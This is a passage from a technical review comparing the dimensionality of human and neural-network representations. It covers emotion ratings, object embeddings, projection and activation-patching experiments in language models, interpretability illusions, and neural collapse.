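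Human ratings had about six effective dimensions, and every model's ratings had slightly fewer. Any given number of principal components also explained more of the variance in the models' ratings than in the human ratings.

Since each model gave only one answer per question, the researchers repeated the human PCA 100 times with one randomly chosen rater for each scenario. This control equalises the number of ratings but not the noise. One person's rating is noisier than an average, which should increase the number of components in the human data and move it further from the models'.

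Noise could account for the whole difference. The averaged human ratings had a reliability of only 0.44, so less than half of their variance reflected differences between scenarios that raters agreed on. If the remaining variance were independent on each of the 17 scales, it would make a true participation ratio of 3 look like 8.9. The real effect is probably smaller, because a rater who finds a scenario unusually unpleasant is likely to give unusual answers to related questions too. A smaller effect could still account for the difference, which is also small.

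A better control is to add as much noise to the models' ratings as there is in the human ratings. The researchers did this in another comparison, which divided the average distance between emotions by the spread within each emotion. The ratio was 1.29 for people and 1.90 to 2.53 for the models. With the added noise, the models' ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80, still above the human ratio. The models therefore separate emotions more sharply than people do, whatever causes the small difference in dimensions.

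Another difference is that people answered all 17 questions about a scenario together, while the models answered each one separately. Answering together may encourage people to keep their ratings consistent, which would lower the number of dimensions in the human ratings.

The number of components was similar for people and models, and the first was mainly pleasantness for both. The second was mainly effort for people, but for the models it was mainly responsibility, such as whether the person or somebody else had caused the situation.

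The difference between people and models was much larger when the researchers counted the scales needed for a particular task. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of emotions apart from the ratings. The classifiers relied on the equivalent of 9.1 scales for people, compared with 2.8 to 4.0 for the models. Noise may again explain some of this difference, since a classifier can compensate for unreliable ratings by combining more of them. Even so, the same ratings gave nearly equal numbers for people and models by one measure and a two- to threefold difference by another.

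### Self-reports, videos and brain scans

A representation built from human ratings doesn't necessarily predict human brain activity best. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared four representations of 2,180 short, emotional videos. They fitted a 30-dimensional SPoSE embedding to each set of odd-one-out choices about the videos' emotional content, then compared the embeddings with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos.

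The embedding from a multimodal model, which processes video as well as text, matched the brain activity best. It beat the embeddings from people's ratings, even when Du, Lu and colleagues combined both kinds of rating. The original ratings matched the brain activity about as well as the embeddings made from them, so fitting an embedding had not weakened the match. Du, Lu and colleagues conclude that rating scales may distort how people represent emotion, and that similarity judgments capture it more faithfully.

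However, the four representations drew on very different information.

| Representation | Information available | Source of the choices | Dimensions kept per video for 95–99% of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model (Qwen2-VL 7B) | Frames from the video | The model's answers | 1–4 |
| Language model (Llama 3.1 70B) | A written description of the video | The model's answers | 3–4 |
| Human emotion categories | The share of raters who reported each of 34 emotions | Calculated from the ratings | 7–10 |
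| Human emotion dimensions | Average scores on 14 scales | Calculated from the ratings | 6–9 |

Du, Lu and colleagues calculated the human odd-one-out choices from the similarity of the rating vectors rather than asking people to choose, so the comparison doesn't separate similarity judgments from ratings. Having people make the same choices about the same videos would be a fairer test, and the researchers recommend it as a next step.

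The multimodal model could also use anything visible in a video. Its instructions were to describe the content and then choose by emotion, so its choices may partly reflect which videos contain animals, faces or fast movement. The scanned viewers saw those things too, and some of the brain areas where the model had an advantage process objects and motion. Ratings on 14 emotional scales leave out nearly all of this visual content, so the model's advantage may come from that content rather than from a better account of emotion.

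All four embeddings have 30 dimensions, so this number gives no information about how they differ. In the human-dimension embedding, the 30 columns hold information from only 14 numbers per video.

As with the 1,854 objects, the last column of the table shows that people needed more dimensions per item than models did. The penalty on weights doesn't explain the difference here, because it was stronger for the human embeddings. One possible explanation is that the calculated human choices contain no trial-to-trial noise, so an embedding may need many small weights to reproduce them, while those weights would matter less for a model's less consistent choices. Each video also kept its own set of dimensions, as each object did, so a range of 1–4 per video doesn't measure the size of the whole space.

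### Concepts from written definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared LLaMA3-70B with both ratings and odd-one-out choices. They gave the model definitions of the 1,854 objects, preceded by examples of definitions paired with the right word. They took the vector from the model's second-to-last layer when it was about to produce the word. For example, the definition "Earth's natural satellite" would give a vector for the moon without naming it.

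The study used 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals rated for size. For each combination, the researchers showed the model two extreme examples, such as a whale and an ant, and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction. An item's position along this direction predicted people's rating of it. The median correlation over the 52 combinations was 0.817, or 0.871 after correcting for the unreliability of the human data. Leaving out the two extreme examples lowered the uncorrected median only slightly, to 0.795.

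These correlations show that the model can represent many properties of objects, but not how many dimensions it uses to do so. Each rating is a single number, so a linear readout needs only one direction for it. Xu and colleagues also collected new vectors for each combination of category and feature, using a prompt about that combination, so the 52 directions don't belong to one fixed representation whose dimensions could be counted.

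The odd-one-out test was harder because the same vectors had to work for every trial, with no prompt about which property mattered. The vectors predicted 52.4% of people's choices, against a ceiling of 67.7%. This is 56% of the possible improvement over guessing. Xu and colleagues fitted no weights to the choices, so their test was stricter than the one in which Muttenthaler and colleagues' best vision models reached 60–61.5%. The difference between those scores can't be attributed to the models alone.

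Errors were most frequent when people's choices depended on colour. Xu and colleagues used the 66-dimensional human embedding to work out which property had decided each choice. The seven properties with the highest failure rates were all colours, including yellow and white, followed by texture and shape. When they tried to predict the human dimensions from the model's vectors, dimensions such as "animal-related" and "food-related" were easy and colours were the hardest. As with the colours missing from ChatGPT-3.5's embedding, at least part of this gap probably comes from the difference in input, and extra dimensions in the model's vector can't make up for information it never received.

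### Equal counts with different content

A count based on variance depends only on the eigenvalues, which don't show what each component represents. Suppose the components with variances of 90, 9 and 1 are pleasantness, effort and responsibility in people's ratings, but pleasantness, responsibility and effort in a model's. The participation ratio is 1.22 for both. Keeping the model's first two components preserves 99% of its variance but drops effort, the second-largest component in people's ratings. The emotion scenarios and Kozlowski and colleagues' word scales both came close to this, with people and the model sharing the first component but differing on the second.

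Sometimes human and model ratings have the same number of factors only because researchers chose the same number for both. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared human and model ratings of feedback for students. A standard rule gave different numbers of factors for the two sets of ratings, but the researchers used five for both to make them comparable. The factors for safety and motivation agreed, but several factors for teaching quality did not.

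Factors can also appear to match by chance, especially if the researcher searches for the best pairing. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 language models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of human respondents. Psychologists often treat a similarity score of 0.85 between two sets of factors as a sign that they are the same. But for 10 of the models, shuffling the questions on one questionnaire gave similar scores, so a score that high was not evidence of a match. The models' answers also merged traits that were separate in people's answers, a difference in content that could show up as a lower number of factors.

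Fixing the number of dimensions and comparing what they predict is more informative. Xu and colleagues reduced LLaMA3-70B's vectors to 66 dimensions, the same number as in the human embedding, and used both to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs of the objects. The two predicted much of the same activity, particularly in areas that respond to whole objects and categories. In early visual areas, the human embedding predicted activity that the model's vectors did not.

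Similar numbers of dimensions are therefore good evidence of similar content only if the researcher left both numbers free to differ, the noise is comparable, and an item's position in one representation predicts its position in the other. In the studies of words and emotional situations, the good–bad or pleasant–unpleasant component comes closest to meeting these conditions. Different numbers don't rule out the same content, since one group may have had fewer raters or more scales that measure the same thing.

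## What a reduced representation can miss about the computation

Most of the tests described so far fit a new readout to a reduced version of a representation to measure how much information the remaining dimensions hold. To test whether the network itself can work with only those dimensions, researchers put the reduced vector back and run the rest of the network. Networks can fail this test even when the reduced vector keeps nearly all the variance, and some that pass it on familiar inputs fail on new ones.

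### Putting the reduced vector back

In-model projection takes five steps.

1. Choose a layer and collect the model's vectors there for a set of inputs.
2. Compute their average, μ, and choose k perpendicular directions of length 1, using PCA or a supervised method. These directions are the columns of a matrix U.
3. Run the model on a test input up to the chosen layer, and replace its vector h with

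$$h'=\mu+UU^\top(h-\mu)$$

4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, with their weights unchanged.
5. Compare the output with what the full model would have produced.

Step 3 keeps the vector's position along the k directions and sets everything else to its average value, which tests whether those directions are enough. In a language model, researchers usually apply it to every token. To test whether the k directions are necessary, they can remove them and keep the rest by replacing $UU^\top$ with $I-UU^\top$, where I is the identity matrix.

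A new readout is trained on the reduced vector, while the network's later layers stay as they were. Suppose two units have equal activations on every input, and the next layer reads only the second. If we keep the first unit and fix the second at its average, a new readout can still predict the original output perfectly from the first. But the network itself now gives the same output for every input, because the only unit the next layer reads no longer varies.

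Projecting representations onto fewer dimensions while the model runs can also make the network look more fragile than it is. The later layers may receive vectors unlike any they received in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from that mismatch rather than from lost information.

### 95% of the variance is not enough for GPT-2

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the representations in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their top principal components. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 47 tokens.

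| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Keeping 99.9% of the variance still triples perplexity. The experiment used only about 8,000 tokens to fit the components, and errors may have built up over the six layers. But the losses are far too large to suggest that GPT-2 predicts text with eight dimensions.

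Part of the explanation is probably that a few very large coordinates can dominate the variance in language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the variance at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In several middle layers, the first principal component accounted for about 93% of the variance, compared with 4–5% in versions of the model with random weights. Just before the output, after a final step that rescales the activations, no component accounted for more than 6%. A threshold based on variance would therefore keep very few directions in those middle layers, whatever information the others carried.

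Salfati suggests treating a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the activations move along it. PCA measures only the variance. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the last layer's output. By the usual measure of overlap, two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%.

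### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied the same problem in networks where they knew what the network had to compute. They trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, so changing any one of them changed the answer. The remaining inputs were noise. The trained network reported both features perfectly on new lists.

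In the network's last hidden layer, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

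Only two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the network's answers, because the network has two outputs and each is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. PCA needs more because it ranks directions by variance, as in the 90-9-1 example with a rating that depends on the third component. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to even later components.

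The hard feature's representation strongly affected the output despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between the representations of lists with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could reverse every answer about the hard feature without changing any about the easy one, and vice versa. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change because the representations of its two values were closer together.

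### Why the hard feature takes up less variance

One cause of the gap in explained variance is the order in which the network learned the two features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that feature explained kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Another cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on could have one hidden unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. It could also have units for "only X" and "only Y", and add them.

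| X | Y | Exactly one on | At least one | Both | Only X | Only Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods always give the right answer. But if the four rows are equally common, the answer explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units. The rest comes from distinctions that don't affect the answer, such as which of the two inputs is on. By contrast, if the feature is the value of X, it explains all the variance in a unit that copies X.

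Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by measuring the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four inputs behind the hard feature, not just by whether their sum was odd. This change alone still left a large gap, but the gap disappeared when they also trained the network on the hard feature first.

Factors other than difficulty also affected how much variance a feature explained. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to explain more variance.

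There were exceptions, so we can't assume that the leading components always contain the simplest features. In one set of experiments, ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. One combination of training methods slightly favoured the hard feature in small networks.

These biases also affect comparisons between networks. Some networks that had learned the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy features. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a close match between a network and a brain may likewise mostly reflect simple features that both represent strongly. The comparisons with human ratings, where pleasantness dominates both representations, could have the same problem.

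### Nested brackets

A projection can preserve a model's behaviour on familiar inputs but lose something the model needs for new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep.

To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, in which each token takes most of its information from the tokens whose key vectors best match its query vector. In the trained models, the first layer seemed to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used this depth to find the matching bracket.

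Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to find the main directions of the second layer's keys and queries. They projected the keys and queries onto the top few directions, left the rest of the model unchanged, and checked how often the model still made the same prediction.

A reduced model with four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions, so four dimensions were not enough to reproduce the original's ability to generalise.

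The original model was right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. An eight-dimensional version made mistakes similar to the original's at shallower depths but did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar sequences.

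The researchers also tried a different simplification, leaving the vectors intact but making each token attend only to the best-matching key. This hardly changed the model's behaviour except on the more deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On some of those sequences, the original had attended most to the correct bracket but enough to others to get the answer wrong. Someone who studied only this simplified model would have overestimated how well the original generalises, whereas someone who studied only the version with reduced keys and queries would have underestimated it.

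### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted correctly, the reduced model agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

The gap between Java and the other languages also varied by type of character. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for spaces and common Java keywords. Reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the unfamiliar languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. Copying a name requires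 finding exactly the right place in the earlier text, while a space can often be predicted from nearby characters.

However, no such gap appeared for Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. The researchers suggest that real code, unlike the artificial sequences, contains other clues that help to predict the right bracket.

One study gives two possible reasons why a reduced representation can miss features that matter in new situations. The inputs used to choose which directions to keep may not have included those features. Or the inputs may have included them, but the features accounted for too little variance to be kept. More varied inputs would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. The study covered only small models and simplified one part at a time.

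### Computing with encrypted numbers

A feature with little variance may be easy to recover once a researcher knows what to look for, but a system can also compute with features that no ordinary readout would find. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version uses the numbers 0 to 99 and wraps around to 0 after 99. To encrypt 3 and 5, we add secret random numbers, such as 17 and 82, which gives 20 and 87. A computer adds these to get 107, which wraps around to 7. To decrypt the result, we subtract 17 and 82 from 7, which gives −92, or 8 after adding 100. The computer has added 3 and 5 while handling only 20, 87 and 7.

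If we choose new random numbers each time, the encrypted values are spread evenly, whatever the original numbers are. Without the secret numbers, neither PCA nor a readout could recover the originals, however many dimensions the researcher kept. Fully homomorphic encryption is far more complicated, but it allows any combination of additions and multiplications. Decrypting the values at any step gives the numbers the ordinary calculation would have had at that step.

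Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can carry out an orderly computation without that order being visible in the geometry of its representations, but it is not evidence that neural networks work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints may push brains and trained networks towards more readable representations.

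### Can changing a direction mislead?

Changing a model's activations can also give a misleading picture of which directions the model uses. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, A and B, and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If B's output changes to match A's, the copied activations seem to carry the relevant information. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, they use

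$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can go wrong in a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first unit holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its activation is always 0. The third alone determines the output.

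The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction has the same effect as patching the third unit. The patch uses the difference in the first unit's value between the inputs to activate the second unit, which would otherwise have stayed at 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch creates a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

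The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave some milk to" and had it supply the last word. The right answer here is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that the model uses information about which name comes first, and that attention heads pass this information along. The small network inside layer 8 seemed to play almost no part. But when the researchers searched that network's activations for a direction that would make GPT-2 favour the wrong name, they found one.

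The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Small network in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the small network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching all the activations there slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model really uses the direction in the residual stream.

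In the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the small network's weights with random ones. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that a component has learned anything relevant.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for these directions, which they see as simply facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for illusions would rule out directions that everybody considers genuine.

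Their example is the third unit of the tiny network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the second part changes it from 1 to 1.8. The direction loses 80% of its effect, so it too counts as an illusion.

That result depends on the length of the vector. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. But the mixed direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2). The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer's axes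 can make the two directions swap roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The evidence from GPT-2 also depends on the measure of success. Patching the direction in the small network changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve a model's preference without changing its answer. But Makelov and colleagues note that GPT-2 usually assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, so halving its preference on a logarithmic scale is a large change for one component. Several components normally contribute to the answer, and three effects of that size would together reverse the answer.

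The reply's criticism of a second experiment is stronger. The conference paper searched for directions that made GPT-2 XL swap one fact for another, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only make the model repeat one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend using many examples to find a direction and different ones to test it.

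The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, patching the residual stream changed 70% of answers and patching the small network changed 4%, close to the original results. The conference paper, which shares an author (Atticus Geiger) with the reply, also says that the problem is worst when the search overfits a small dataset, and it recommends working in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. On both accounts, researchers may be able to control an answer through one direction even though the model normally produces it in some other way.

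### A two-dimensional subspace for logic

The strongest support for low-dimensional accounts comes from tests that keep or remove a subspace (the space spanned by a set of directions) and then try new kinds of input. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, did this with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. The models judged short arguments such as "If the lamp is new, it is green. The lamp is green. Therefore, the lamp is new", answering 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. (This one is invalid, since an old lamp could also be green.)

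The researchers trained the directions to keep the projected model's output as close as possible to the original model's, instead of using PCA. The number of dimensions needed fell sharply in later layers. Two were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, and one was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. The table shows the average accuracy of the two models, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Arguments | Full model | Only the subspace kept | Subspace removed |
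|---|---|---|---|
| New subject matter | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| New ways of phrasing the rule | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Invented words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The pattern reversed on factual questions, multiplication and remembering words, where keeping only the subspace ruined performance and removing it had little effect. The subspace is therefore fairly specific to judging these arguments. It also works for phrasings the researchers did not use to find it.

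But this doesn't mean that the models reason in one or two dimensions. The earlier layers all used complete vectors, and after the projection every token still had its own one or two numbers, so the model kept far more than two numbers for the whole argument. In Qwen, a linear readout could already classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly by layer 21. The subspace at layer 22 may therefore mostly encode this binary classification, which needs only one direction. Gemma may have had more left to compute. Its vectors formed clusters by type of argument, and validity became almost perfectly readable only at layer 24.

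Kean and Boix-Adsera also checked whether the subspace carried only the choice between the answers "1" and "2". In the last layer they tested in Qwen, it seemed to, because removing it ruined performance on factual questions with those answer labels but not with the labels A and B. At layer 22, removing the subspace left factual knowledge largely intact, so the answer labels don't explain the result there. Keeping only the subspace and removing it both hurt performance on multi-step deductions about invented categories, so the subspace does not contain everything the models need for logic.

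Tests that keep only a subspace or remove it don't fully show which directions a model normally uses. In the tiny network that copies its input, the disputed mixed direction would pass both tests. Keeping only that direction turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is still x. Removing it leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0. Makelov and colleagues consider such problems less likely in the residual stream, where Kean and Boix-Adsera worked, because information has no other route past that point.

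### Larger models and missing mechanisms

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace without using the model's answers to choose it. They again used the task of naming an object from its definition, this time with Llama 3.1 70B and other models. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama was right 88% of the time. The researchers looked for directions that represented the words in a similar way across the middle and late layers.

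They then tested the effects of removing the subspace, keeping only the subspace, and moving differences between concepts from one set of examples to another, using random subspaces of the same size as a control. They conclude that the subspace is central to the model's predictions. They did not choose the subspace's directions for their effect on the output, so this effect is less likely to be a product of the search.

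The subspace appeared just as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance rose sharply. A model can therefore rely on a limited subspace in layers where its representations occupy more dimensions than before.

Finding a subspace that affects the output also doesn't mean that researchers have found everything that does. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people usually use methods such as PCA or regression to choose what to change, so they may never test features with little variance. A strong change along one direction can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute. Researchers could control Gemma's choices between tasks through one direction, but removing that direction changed almost none of the choices, so being able to control them didn't explain how the model normally made them.

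Lampinen and colleagues still think that analysing representations is useful, because the strongly represented features they found did affect their networks' behaviour. They recommend describing the behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their network with two outputs, this check would quickly show that the easy feature has no effect on half of the answers. Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's behaviours, so a projection that preserves every tested behaviour may still remove something that affects an untested one.

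## Whether low dimensionality comes from the network, the task or the stimuli

Suppose a readout from six dimensions of a network's representation predicts people's similarity ratings of photographs about as well as the full vector does. Training may have given the network a compact description of the things in the photographs. But it is also possible that the ratings depend on only a few distinctions, or that the photographs differ in only a few ways. In either case, six dimensions could be enough in almost any network. Repeating the test under different conditions can separate these explanations, which a single count can't do.

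### What each explanation predicts

If photographs of a cup vary only in the cup's height and colour, their representations form a surface of at most two dimensions in any ordinary network, trained or not. A low dimension count for these photographs would therefore be little evidence of what the network had learned. The table shows how a supervised count should change under four controls, if there are enough data to find the useful directions.

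| Change to the test | Training produced a compact structure | The task needs few distinctions | The stimuli vary in few ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an untrained copy of the network | Higher count, or much lower accuracy | Still low | Still low |
| Use more varied stimuli | Still low | Still low, unless they bring in new distinctions | Higher |
| Predict more behaviours for the same stimuli | Still low | Higher | Still low |
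| Use an earlier layer | Higher | Still low | Still low |

The network, the task and the stimuli can all contribute to a low number of dimensions. The full vector's accuracy also matters, because if it predicts almost nothing, very few dimensions may be enough to match it. Paris and Finn's count for brain recordings was low even for a randomly initialised GPT-2, so training can't be the whole explanation there. Jha and colleagues varied the number of photographs and classes but didn't collect new human judgments.

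### Ten classes, nine dimensions

Training a network to classify can produce a low number of dimensions by itself. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies essentially every training image correctly. In the last layer before the classifier, the representations of each class gather around their average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far from the overall average and from each other. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse and found it in three types of image network and seven datasets.

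If there are K classes of equal size, their averages sum to zero once we subtract the overall average. Any one of them is therefore determined by the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. If we scale them to length 1 and write c for the cosine of the angle between any two, the squared length of their sum gives

$$0=K+K(K-1)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle in a plane, with 120 degrees between them. The averages of ten classes span nine dimensions, with about 96 degrees between any two (a cosine of −1/9). The variance is the same in all nine dimensions, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 9. Eight principal components hold only 88.9% of the variance, so a 95% threshold also gives 9. This result reflects the number of labels, and is the same whether the layer has 512 units or 4,096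 and whether the classes are digits or animals.

Telling the ten classes apart can take fewer than nine dimensions. When projected onto two well-chosen directions, the ten points form the corners of a regular decagon, and a linear readout can still pick out each corner. Neighbouring corners are only about a fifth as far apart as the original points, so this works only if the clusters are tight. Similarly, Jha and colleagues found that a layer of eight units can separate 100 classes.

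Neural collapse matters most when people choose among the same categories the network learned, as in the tests with ResNet-18 and ten kinds of object. If most choices follow the categories, nine dimensions will predict them well, even if people notice many other differences between the photographs. Neural collapse is a weaker explanation for the low counts in VGG-19, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow up to 999 dimensions.

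### Collapse on new images

Behavioural tests usually use images that were not in the network's training set, and the collapse is much less complete for those images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class averages. In many networks this ratio fell close to zero for the training images, but it stayed well above zero for new images in every combination of network and dataset they tried. The remaining variance within a class can carry information about how its images differ.

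Hui and colleagues also explain why complete collapse on new images would be harmful. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If it mapped every image to one of two points, the representation would have one dimension. No readout could then distinguish the five kinds within a group, or exceed 20% accuracy on all ten.

They tested a milder version of this by training a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle. They saved the network at several stages and retrained each version to distinguish all eight kinds. The versions with more collapse on the original training images were less accurate after retraining. The same happened when a smaller network learned to separate odd from even digits and then had to name each digit.

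Papyan and colleagues, however, report that training past zero training error raised accuracy on new images from the original classes in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. Longer training changes more than the amount of collapse, so this doesn't show that collapse caused the gain. The two findings are compatible, since a network can get better at predicting the labels it was trained on while becoming a worse starting point for learning finer ones.

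Comparing layers helps to show whether the training labels cause low dimensionality. In a small network with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer least. They call this experiment preliminary. Still, if the number of dimensions is low only near the output, the labels are a likely cause.

Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one pass through their data don't show this collapse, because they never fit the training set completely. Developers often train large language models this way, so a low dimension count in a language model needs another explanation.

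### Training often adds dimensions

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that trained image networks had higher-dimensional representations in their convolutional layers than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if learning meant compression. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio, using 10,000 photographs. It also tended to rise in deeper layers, and was higher after training on varied photographs than after training on indoor scenes alone. They left out the fully connected layers near the output, where dimensionality is more likely to collapse.

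The test images also affect which layers look compact. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) ran two sets of images through the same ResNet-50, made resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in its input. With pictures of textures, the variance was spread over more components in early layers than in late ones. With pictures of objects, the order was reversed. Whether the network appears to compress images in its later layers therefore depends on which images the researcher chose.

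### The peak in the middle layers

The number of dimensions in language models also changes from layer to layer. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied GRIDE to the last-token representations of 20-word passages in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimates were in the tens, compared with an ambient dimension of 4,096. In four of the models, the estimates had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it came later, at about layers 17 to 23.

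The peak depends on both training and the input. As Pythia, one of the models, was trained, intrinsic dimension grew at every layer and the peak became sharper. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the source texts, the estimates stayed low throughout the trained models. Shuffling doesn't change how common each word is, so the peak can't come from vocabulary alone. It also can't come only from repeated final words, which distorted Osman and colleagues' comparison of nouns and prepositions.

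Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer to find out what information it held. Sentence length became harder to recover around the start of the peak in dimension. Accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning, such as whether a sentence was well formed or described events in a plausible order, was generally at or near its maximum within the peak. The same was true for detecting toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy then stayed high in later layers while the dimension fell, so a high dimension isn't necessary for retaining this information.

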